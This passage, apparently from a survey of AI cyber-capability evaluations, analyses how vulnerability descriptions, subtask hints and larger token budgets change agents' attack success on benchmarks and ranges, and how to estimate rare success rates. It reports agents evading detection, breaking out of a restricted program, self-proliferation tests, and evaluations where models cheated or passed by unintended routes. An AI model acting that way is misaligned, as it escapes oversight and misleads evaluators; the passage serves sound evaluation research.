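*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) compares only two conditions, with and without the description from the US government's vulnerability database, on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. Three scaffolds ran GPT-4o for up to 30 steps, five times per task. The results section gives the best success rates as 13% without a description and 25% with one, but the introduction gives 13% as the best rate with a description, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

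AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, was the one scaffold that solved more tasks in five attempts without the description than with it. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that it had sometimes discovered a weakness that was easier to exploit than the described one. CVE-Bench accepts any of eight kinds of damage, such as making the site unavailable or reading a secret table, whichever weakness the agent used. A description can therefore lower an agent's success rate by directing it to a harder route.

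The same behaviour would have scored zero in CyberGym, where only the intended weakness counts. BountyBench falls in between because any weakness its designers have recorded counts. Unaided scores, where the agent gets no description, are therefore not comparable across benchmarks. The benchmark version also matters, because *CVE-Bench* has changed since these results and *CyberEvolver* (2026) uses version 2.1.

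### Descriptions, subtasks and real attackers

A vulnerability description removes most of the search at once, but the agent still has to decide what to do first and how to use the information. Subtask questions only narrow the search, but they set the order of work and give the agent the next subtask even if it wouldn't have thought of it.

Descriptions have raised scores far more than Cybench's subtasks did. Full reports multiplied the average success rate in BountyBench by more than ten, whereas agents in Cybench's scaffold comparison solved at most four more of the 40 tasks with subtask guidance. But descriptions are not necessarily better hints in general. A CTF player already knows that a small set of files contains a planted weakness, so a description saves less searching there than in hundreds of thousands of lines of real code. Descriptions also help little with the later steps of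 a long attack, where a subtask can tell the agent what to do after it has gained access.

A description is the more realistic kind of help, because anyone can read a public advisory and attackers also study patches to work out what they fix. An agent's success rate with the advisory therefore estimates a real danger, that attackers will exploit systems whose owners have been slow to update. A defender is more likely to have the crash trace, since Wang and colleagues produce it by running an input that already triggers the crash. An agent given the full report in BountyBench is in the position of an organisation that has to confirm a weakness someone has reported to it.

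Outside a classroom, subtask questions have no source comparable to an advisory. The closest equivalent is an expert who directs the agent, like the helper in AutoPenBench, but a person with that knowledge might not need the agent. Solver code is even less like an advisory because it contains part of the attack.

Even the advisory condition simplifies an attacker's situation. Wang and colleagues removed vulnerabilities whose descriptions gave too little detail about the location or cause, but real advisories are often vague. In CVE-Bench, the agent receives the address of an application that is certain to be vulnerable. A real attacker would first have to find an unpatched application, and might have to avoid detection while doing so.

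## Unguided runs with more attempts and more tokens

An attacker without an advisory or an expert to consult can still run an agent again, let it run longer or wait for a better model. None of these gives the agent any information about the solution, but on Cybench they soon produced better results than subtask guidance had.

### Ten attempts at Cybench

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a government body, tested models on all 40 Cybench tasks in late 2024, jointly with its British counterpart. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI added OpenAI's o1 and ran the older models again. Each model got ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call in each message. Zhang and colleagues had allowed three attempts of 15 steps. These are the December results:

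| Model | Average success of a single attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 27.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' best guided scores were 27.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably the June version, and 22.5% for GPT-4o. With ten unguided attempts, each model solved two more tasks than it had in its best guided result. Even a single unguided attempt came close to the guided scores, which counted the best of three attempts.

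The extra messages explain only part of this improvement, because US AISI had also repaired some of the tasks and given its agents more tools, including one for analysing compiled programs. When US AISI recalculated the November scores as if every run had stopped after 15 messages, all the models scored considerably lower. So Cybench's original limit had cut off runs that would have succeeded. Guided runs also had about six more steps per task than unguided ones.

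Most of these models gained little from more messages past a certain point. Halving the message limit from 100 to 50 lowered the score of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than one percentage point. Only o1 kept solving more tasks after the others had levelled off.

Repeated attempts solved fewer tasks than the pass@k formula might suggest. In November, the October version succeeded in 26.5% of its attempts. If it had succeeded at that rate on every task, ten attempts per task would have solved about 95% of the tasks. The actual figure was 32.5%, because the model nearly always solved the easy tasks and failed 27 others all ten times. By the calculation used above for OpenAI's range, ten failures on a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, but it is very unlikely that many of the 27 tasks had rates near that limit.

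A better model could reliably solve a task that weaker models had failed on every attempt. On a cryptography task called Permuted, the four older models failed all 40 of their attempts in December, while o1 succeeded in all ten of its attempts. o1 also solved two other cryptography tasks that none of the older models had solved, as well as every task that at least one of them had solved.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved a task with a first solve time of 2 hours 3 minutes when Zhang and colleagues gave it both guidance and a pseudoterminal, but all 50 unguided attempts at that task in December failed. No model in the joint tests solved a task with a first solve time above 75 minutes.

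The scores also depend on details of the set-up. All four models in both reports did better in December on the task Back to the Past, with the June version of Claude going from succeeding in four of ten attempts to all ten. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all four, so US AISI had probably changed something in the task or the agent. Differences of a few points between separately published Cybench scores are therefore hard to interpret, even for the same model and the same 40 tasks.

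### Hints for three tasks the model had failed

UK AISI used hints in the November test to find the least outside knowledge or work that would let Claude 3.5 Sonnet finish a task. The tester could put more information about the solution in the prompt, or step in during a run to approve, edit or redirect what the model wrote. UK AISI tried this on three tasks from its own collection that the model had failed without help, and the model still did not complete any of them.

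- In one, it consistently identified two of the three vulnerabilities, but could not exploit the cryptographic one at the centre of the task, even with further hints.
- In another, it sometimes suggested the right vulnerability. The tester then gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack.
- In the last, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan once it understood the task, but could not carry the plan out.

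As with the rough plan in OpenAI's range, the model had more trouble carrying out steps than finding them. Three tasks are too few to say how common this is, and the results depend on what the tester chose to reveal. They do show why hints may leave the score at zero, since the model made no progress on the second task even with nearly as much help as OpenAI's solver code provided.

A month later, UK AISI reported no such hints for o1, citing limited time, and listed manual probing among the things it would have done with more time. OpenAI stopped reporting runs in which the model was given a plan after August 2025. Mayoral-Vilches's subtask scores are unusual among recent tests of frontier models because they come from guided runs.

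### Later scores and missing tasks

By 2026, unguided agents were solving most of Cybench. In Mayoral-Vilches's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 tasks (82%) in at most three attempts each. This result isn't directly comparable with the joint institutes' scores because the tests left out seven of Cybench's 40 tasks. GPT-5.5's score on all 40 would be between 67.5%, if it failed all seven, and 85%, if it solved them all. Even the lower figure is far above the 45% that o1 reached with ten attempts.

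Evaluators often have good reason to leave tasks out. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) uses InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 exercises from a practice platform for high-school students. The paper excluded some tasks that were unsolvable and fixed technical problems in the test program. Both changes can raise a score without improving the agent, and evaluators have to make both before concluding that an agent needs hints, because neither guidance nor more computing time can solve a broken exercise.

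### Longer runs

Most later experiments measure the budget in tokens, counting both what a model reads and what it writes. Larger budgets mostly raised costs for older models, because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. That changed with models released around November 2025, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. UK AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on some of its own. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

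Both organisations used compaction or something similar. UK AISI acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a large budget seems to depend partly on the model.

The gains are expensive. UK AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

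Each doubling of the token budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. UK AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, to about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. So far, runs at the 50-million limit have cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

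An evaluator can also divide the same tokens among many short attempts. Twenty-five attempts at 2 million tokens each use no more tokens than one attempt at 50 million. If the 5% in this example were the success rate on one particular task, at least one of the 25 attempts would succeed about 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long run. But if the 5% were an average over many tasks, most of which the model never solves in a short run, repeated attempts would add very little, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench.

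Long tasks require a large token budget for each attempt. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A single run of 100 million tokens might finish it, but ten runs of 10 million would all fail. The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore takes an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, so a fixed budget rules out the longest tasks first.

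Larger token budgets greatly increase time horizons. UK AISI's 80% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, it rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is shaky because it depends on a fitted curve as much as on observed successes. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more.

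Results on individual tasks give firmer evidence. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When UK AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. If UK AISI had looked only at the runs with the limit, it might have concluded that the model needed help with that task.

### Complete runs on two ranges

UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI counts the steps an agent completes but doesn't give them to the agent as subtasks. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16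 and never finished.

The average of 22 steps combines two different groups of runs. If the three complete runs count as 32 steps each, the other seven stopped after about 18 on average, not much further than Opus 4.6. An evaluator who saw only the averages would have seen a moderate improvement and missed that the model could now complete the attack.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. UK AISI attributes the change in Mythos Preview's results to the newer version. The results on this range alone are weak evidence for that, since two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes in about 26% of such comparisons. The newer version also completed UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which adds to the evidence because no model had completed it before. Cooling Tower simulates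 an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

Neither range resembles a well-defended company. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for it, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Even when an agent completes a run, someone still needs to read the log to check how it did so. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI had a similar problem when a model passed its Leaked Token scenario by an unintended route.

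### Single skills and whole operations

Irregular tests the same models on challenges with a single objective, such as exploiting one weakness, and on the multi-stage scenarios of CyScenarioBench. Guidance makes a long task more like a series of single challenges, so the comparison shows how performance changes when an agent has to link them without help. When Irregular introduced the scenarios in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, recent models had mostly saturated its single challenges, including hard ones, but none of the models it had tested had solved a scenario.

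Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the same pattern in GPT-5.2-Codex, which was strong on separate skills but completed no scenario. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4-Thinking completed some scenarios and clearly improved on GPT-5.2-Thinking. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers that model's successor.

| Model | Single-objective challenges | Scenarios |
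|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Strong | None completed |
| GPT-5.4-Thinking | Strong | Some completed |
| GPT-5.5 | All solved | More than GPT-5.4-Thinking |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All 22 medium and hard ones solved | 7 of 11 completed |

Success on single challenges seems to be necessary for completing scenarios, but it predicts little about how many a model will complete. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, showed about as much technical depth on limited tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios, however, and the other two models did better. Irregular attributes the difference to the need for sustained work over long chains of dependent steps, not to the difficulty of the techniques.

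Counting a challenge as solved after one success also hides how unreliable an agent is. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 98% of its attempts at Irregular's network challenges and 91% of those in vulnerability research, but only 56% of those that required it to avoid detection. It averaged 28% across the scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, the model succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at the seven it completed at least once. Weakness at avoiding detection may account for some of the failures in scenarios, so poor planning may not fully explain why the model did worse on them than on single challenges.

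Similarly, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of attacks, but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target without help.

### Compute in place of guidance

Evaluators introduced guidance partly because they could not tell agents apart when scores were near zero. Better models and larger budgets have solved that problem for narrow security tasks. UK AISI now keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Mayoral-Vilches's limit of five steps per subtask serves a similar purpose.

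A long run can also replace a hint by giving the agent time to find the information itself. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had to break out of a restricted program. It searched the program's public code and found a correction the developers had made 55 minutes before the test began. The model suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, and it completed the challenge five hours after the correction appeared. The agent had found a patch on its own, which is the kind of help the evaluator gives at CyberGym's highest level.

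Existing tests do not show whether more compute achieves this more efficiently than guidance, because those with the largest budgets had no guided condition and the guided experiments mostly used small budgets and older models. Running the same model on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens, with and without a rough plan, would show how much of the remaining failure a plan could prevent. Repeating the guided run with 10 million tokens would show how many tokens the plan saves.

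Giving a model more compute also reveals little about why it fails. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so UK AISI could not tell whether it could attack the industrial part. Starting a run beyond the obstacle would have tested this directly. A newer version completed the whole range, but that does not establish whether the first version could have attacked the industrial part.

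Guidance would be most useful today on tests where scores are still low, such as Irregular's FrontierCyber. But FrontierCyber's challenges use current commercial and open-source products with no planted weaknesses, so nobody can divide a solution into subtasks until an agent or a person finds one.

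## Estimating unguided success from partial and guided runs

If an agent has failed a task in every run, its success rate could be 5% or one in a million, and finding out with more full runs is slow. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate such rates from runs that are easier to complete. In the milestone method, the evaluator starts the agent at each milestone in turn and multiplies the success rates. In expert best-of-N, a person helps the agent finish, and the evaluator discounts the result for the help. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods and found that they underestimate what agents can do.

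### Multiplying the steps

The milestone method estimates the chance of completing the whole task as

p = p(1) × p(2 given 1) × p(3 given 1 and 2) × …

The first factor is the agent's chance of reaching the first milestone. Each later factor is its chance of reaching the next milestone after passing the earlier ones, and the evaluator measures each of these in separate runs.

The agent in the earlier example completes each of five steps half of the time, so it finishes the task in about 3% of its runs. Ten full runs would all fail about 73% of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and a single success would give an estimate of 10%. If the evaluator instead ran each step ten times, they might count 4, 6, 5, 5 and 6 successes. Multiplying the five success rates gives 3.6%, which is close to the true rate. This estimate would be zero only if all ten runs of at least one step failed, which happens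 about 0.5% of the time.

The milestone estimate in this example has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for an estimate from ten full runs. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because ten runs at each of five steps use 50 step attempts, while a full run that stops at its first failure uses fewer than two on average. About 26 full runs would therefore take the same number of attempts. An estimate from those runs would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and there would still be a 44% chance that all of them failed.

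For equal numbers of runs, the milestone estimate never has the higher variance. Let N be the number of runs, per milestone or in full, and let a(i) = 1/p(i) − 1, where p(i) is the success rate at step i. If the measurements are independent,

- variance with full runs = p² × [(1 + a(1)) × (1 + a(2)) × … − 1] / N
- variance with milestones = p² × [(1 + a(1)/N) × (1 + a(2)/N) × … − 1]

Expanding both lines gives the same terms, except that a term with several a's is divided by N once in the first line and several times in the second. Højmark and colleagues prove the result with a formula that omits these terms, which slightly understates the variance of the milestone estimate, but the conclusion still holds when they are included.

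### The path and the starting state

Multiplying the factors requires no assumptions about the agent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses a similar product for the phases of an attack, points out that the product follows from the chain rule of probability, provided that each factor is conditional on success in all the earlier phases. But an evaluator who measures the factors assumes that every successful run passes all the milestones in the chosen order, and that the test of each step starts from the kind of state the agent would reach by itself.

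Phuong and colleagues started the agent from a "golden" solution, in which a person had written the earlier steps. Højmark and colleagues instead continued from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. This choice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose an agent settles on a strategy at the start, chooses the right one half of the time, and then passes either all five steps or none. Its true success rate is 50%. If it chooses a strategy afresh from each golden state, it will pass each step half of the time, and the product of the five pass rates will be about 3%. If the evaluator continues the agent's own successful runs, the right strategy is already in memory, so the agent passes every later step and the product matches the true rate of 50%.

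A golden solution can also make the estimate too high, because it has no false leads, while an agent's own memory may be full of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model could sustain a task for longer when its context included fewer of its earlier turns, and so fewer of its mistakes. A new step budget at every milestone would also raise the estimate, like the extra steps in Cybench's guided runs. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by carrying over the number of messages each run had left. With their approach, though, if only a few runs pass a milestone, every later test starts from the same few texts, which may be unusually good or bad.

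Some recent security results show that success rates on separate challenges are a poor substitute for the conditional rates. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,148 simulated networks with three objectives each, where an agent can reach each later objective only through the one before. The last column below shows what an evaluator would predict by assuming the three objectives are independent and equally hard.

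| Model | Reached the first objective | Reached all three | First rate cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 8.7% |

The prediction is too low for every model, and for GPT-5.6-Luna it is just over a third of the real figure. The later objectives may be easier than the first, or the runs that pass the first may come mostly from networks that suit the agent. Each model had only one run on each network under these conditions, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

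As with pass@k, the evaluator has to do the calculation for each task separately and then average the results. If an agent passes each of two steps 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another, its average pass rate is 50% per step. Multiplying those averages gives 25%, but the agent finishes 41% of its runs, the average of 81% on the first task and 1% on the second.

The results in *RangeFactory* also come from agents that knew which services to attack, their known vulnerabilities and the credentials required. Kimi-K3 finished 55.7% of the networks with this information and 15.4% when given only an entry address and the objective. The product of conditional rates measured in guided runs therefore estimates guided success, however precise it is. AutoPenBench's stage rates and UK AISI's step counts come from full runs instead, so they do not measure how an agent would perform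 on steps it never reached.

### Expert best-of-N and help in bits

When an agent cannot pass a milestone at all, the product is zero, and Phuong and colleagues turned to expert best-of-N. Before each action, the model writes N proposals, which the evaluator sorts from most to least probable according to the model's own probabilities. An expert goes down the list and picks the first proposal that seems likely to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the expert's help counts as

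log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Adding up the bits over the whole run and converting them into a probability gives

p = 2^(−bits) = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

where i₁, i₂ and so on are the positions of the chosen proposals. The formula treats 1/(i(i + 1)) as the probability, before anyone has seen the list, that the expert will choose number i. These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and over an endless list they add up to 1. A less probable choice carries more information, so the formula charges more for a proposal further down.

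In the earlier puzzle with the locked document, a run might go like this:

| Chosen action | Position on the list | Factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the letters | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| Search them for a pet's name | 3 | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| Reverse the name | 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| Use it to open the document | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| Whole run | | 1/288, or 0.35% | 8.2 |

Google has published both kinds of result for its own models. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) used ten self-proliferation tasks, which test whether an agent could copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running. None of the three models finished any task.

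| Model | Milestones reached, of 45 | Tasks with every milestone reached | Expert bits for all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 2 | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 1 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16 | 1 | 13,026 |

Milestones and bits rank the models in the same order, but the bits make no sense as probabilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed about 1,100 bits per task, which would mean a success rate below one in 10^300. The milestone method would give usable estimates for the few tasks where a model reached every milestone but never finished a full run. None of the ten tasks was a CTF-style security task. Riviere and colleagues also ran CTFs, but reported only how many the models solved.

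### A test on ten tasks

To check the estimates, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that agents complete often enough to measure the true success rate. They used ten tasks, none of them about security. The agents ran short programs, solved logic and arithmetic problems, and searched folders for puzzles. GPT-4o attempted six tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four. Each task had between two and eight milestones, and the researchers chose tasks where every step depends on the one before, which should suit the milestone method.

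Each task was run 100 times in full and 100 times from each milestone. Strict scoring of the full runs required the right answer at every milestone, in order, while a second scoring method looked only at the final answer. Expert best-of-N used three runs per task, with 16 proposals at each step.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N | Full runs, every milestone in order | Full runs, final answer only |
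|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 5.0% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 0.0% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 13.8% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 1.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 0.4% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 5.5% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 1.7% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 0.2% | 58% | 91% |
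| Double then double | 95.2% | 0.4% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 44.4% | 3.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |

Under strict marking, the milestone estimates were good. Only one task, the agent script, had a success rate outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval, and that may be due to chance. The agent succeeded in one of 100 full runs of that task, which would happen about 26% of the time if the true rate were 0.3%, the top of the interval.

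When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the success rate was above the confidence interval. Expert best-of-N did much worse. It gave a lower estimate for the freon task, which the agent solved in 91% of its runs, than for the agent script task, which the agent solved in 3%.

The test continued the agent's own runs, so it does not show how accurate the method is with the golden solutions that Phuong and colleagues used. Also, only one of the ten tasks was anywhere near as hard as those the methods were designed for. Evaluators most need estimates for tasks with very low success rates, but those estimates are also the hardest to check, because measuring a rate of one in 10,000 directly would take tens of thousands of runs.

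### Why the milestone estimate is too low

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from runs that succeeded without passing every milestone in order. Across the ten tasks, 582 full runs ended with the right answer, but only 461 of them also submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The other 121, about a fifth of the successes, took another route, guessed, or made an error that did not affect the result. On the scavenger hunt, such runs made up 33 of the 79 successes.

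The milestone method estimates the chance of success along one path and leaves out any others. In the example of five steps at 50% each, suppose the agent also has a shortcut that works in 5% of runs. Its real success rate is then about 8%, but the product of the step probabilities is still 3%. More runs per milestone would make that estimate more precise but would not correct for the missing shortcut.

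The bias was probably smaller in this test than it would be in unguided runs, because the prompt told the agent when to submit intermediate answers. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex and allow more solutions. Milestones along the intended route would have missed AutoGPT's easier attacks in CVE-Bench and GPT-5.2-Codex's success in OpenAI's Leaked Token scenario.

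### Why best-of-N is worse

Højmark and colleagues explain the error of expert best-of-N by comparing it to importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. The evaluator draws samples from a process that produces the event more often, then corrects for this by multiplying each result by a weight:

weight = probability under normal conditions / probability under the altered conditions

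Unlike in an unguided run, an expert chooses the actions here. If nearly every proposal at a step would make progress, the expert's choice changes almost nothing, so the step's weight should be close to 1. But best-of-N never gives a step a weight above 1/2, even when the expert takes the first proposal. Ten such steps reduce the estimate to less than 0.1%, however easy they are.

The simplest of the ten tasks, "Double then double", is a clear example. The agent submits the number 1, then doubles it repeatedly, with eight milestones in all. It succeeded in 96% of its full runs, but the best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. Choosing the first proposal eight times gives an estimate of (1/2)⁸, which is also 0.4%, so the estimate probably reflects only the length of the task. The estimates were too low even though the researchers left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised them.

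No formula can convert bits into an accurate success rate for every task, because tasks with the same number of bits can have very different success rates. Suppose an easy task has 8 bits and a hard one has 20. Adding twelve trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing a greeting, brings it to 20 bits but hardly changes how often the agent succeeds.

Bits may still be useful for comparing models on the same task, since each has to get through the same trivial steps. Even then, bits are counted for one choice if a model combines five commands in one action, but for five choices if it issues them separately. The result also depends on the expert, because a more cautious one might reject the first proposal and accept the fourth.

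### When every milestone run fails

An agent may fail every full run and every run from every milestone. The product is then zero, but the real success rate could be higher. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails ten runs at each. These 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, by the calculation used above for OpenAI's range but with 97.5% confidence. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. By comparison, 40 failed full runs would rule out only rates above 8.8% for the whole task.

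An attacker can try more than once, however, and Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the risk then depends on what a failed attempt erases. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. For k milestones and B attempts, they derive these limits:

- if every failure sends the agent back to the start: success rate ≤ (B − k + 1) × product
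- if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed: success rate ≤ C(B, k) × product

C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from B. With four milestones and ten attempts, the multiplier is 7 if the agent always has to start again and 210 if it keeps its progress. We can therefore conclude from the 40 failures in the example that an agent that always has to start again has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. The second case is probably closer to a cyber range, where an agent that fails to enter one machine usually still has access to the previous one.

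These limits rest on the same two assumptions as the milestone method, in a stricter form. The agent must have no other route, and its chance of passing a milestone must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The agent that settles on a strategy at the start breaks the second condition, because once it has passed one step it is certain to pass the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test gives no information about whether this condition holds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) similarly warns that, in staged reasoning, a limit that holds on average for separate inputs may not hold for the results of earlier stages.

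### Using milestones only to direct the search

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow better estimators from the study of rare events in physics and engineering. One of their suggestions was weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have since adapted to language models. It works as follows:

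1. The evaluator starts a fixed number of responses, all with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. At set points, the program pauses them and sorts them into groups by how promising they look.
3. It copies responses in small groups and drops some from large ones, and shares each group's total weight equally among the responses that remain in it.
4. At the end, it adds up the weights of the responses in which the event occurred.

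Eight responses each start with a weight of 1/8. If one looks promising at the first pause, the program might make four copies of it, each with a weight of 1/32, and keep four of the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32. If two of the copies and none of the rest then produce the event, the estimate is 2/32, or about 6%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, so a poor measure of progress makes the estimate less precise but not too high or too low on average. This removes the main fault of the milestone method. An evaluator could use milestones to measure an agent's progress, and a run that skipped one would still count if it reached the goal. The evaluator would not need a golden solution or an expert's choices, since the model itself produces every step.

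The experiments so far involve single text responses, such as stories that turn toxic, rather than agents. Copying a half-finished response only requires copying text, but to copy an agent's run, an evaluator would also have to duplicate every machine the agent has changed. This is easy for a CTF in one container and hard for a network of 50 computers. If no run gets past the first milestone, there is no later progress to copy and the estimate is still zero. Only a test from a prepared state can then show how the agent would handle the rest.

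Other new estimators also deal with text rather than long tasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) includes an estimator that multiplies conditional probabilities, as the milestone method does, but sets the levels during the calculation rather than having a person define them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how often a model will face unusually risky prompts after release, even when the evaluation contained none. It forecasts risk that varies between prompts, whereas an agent on a cyber range may get the same prompt every time and fail at a different step.

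## What a guided score says about capability

A guided success shows that a model finished a task with outside help. How much of that success is due to the model depends on the help, which varied widely between experiments.

| Experiment | Who supplied the help | What it contained | What else changed | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, one attempt | Researchers, in advance | Questions about each step | Five steps per subtask instead of 15 in all | Eight models from 2024 | 9.7% to 10.9% of tasks |
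| Cybench, four scaffolds, best of three | Researchers, in advance | Questions about each step | Five steps per subtask instead of 15 in all | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Gains of 0 to 10 points |
| AutoPenBench | A person who followed the run | Subtasks and corrections | Memory cleared after each subtask | GPT-4o | 21% to 64% of tasks |
| Fixed task tree | Designers, in advance | A general method, with no facts about the target | A program kept the plan | Llama-3-8B, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4 | Gains of 58, 56 and 3 points in subtasks |
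| OpenAI range, rough plan | OpenAI, in advance | Parts of the network and their order | None reported | o3, o4-mini | No network finished either way |
| OpenAI range, solver code | OpenAI, in advance | Part of a working solution | Single attempts instead of 12 | o3, o4-mini | None to both networks |
| One-day vulnerabilities | Public database | Description of the weakness | None reported | GPT-4 | 7% to 87% of tasks |
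| BountyBench | The original finder's report | Full account of the weakness | A script to check the attack | Eight agents | 4% to 47% of tasks |
| UK AISI hints | A person who followed the run | Up to a strategy and an outline of the code | The person could edit the agent's text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None of three tasks finished |

### Why the gains differ so much

Subtask guidance raised scores by an average of about one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues gave eight models a single attempt at each Cybench task, but by 42 points in AutoPenBench. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which allows a closer comparison. With one attempt per task, guidance raised its Cybench score from five tasks to seven, a gain of five percentage points.

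Task difficulty explains part of the remaining gap. According to the task-by-task results of Zhang and colleagues, guided agents solved only 11 of the 40 Cybench tasks across all scaffolds. On those 11, GPT-4o's two extra tasks amount to a gain of 18 points. That is still less than half the gain in AutoPenBench, where a person could react to the agent's mistakes. But a large gain does not require a person, since BountyBench's written reports added 43 points. Both these reports and AutoPenBench's helper drew on detailed knowledge of the target.

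Extra steps may explain much of the small gain from guidance on Cybench. Guided and unguided runs both have 15 steps on tasks with three subtasks, and the guided agent gets more only on tasks with more subtasks. The table counts each successful combination of agent and task once.

| Runs | Three subtasks, unguided | Three subtasks, guided | Four or more, unguided | Four or more, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
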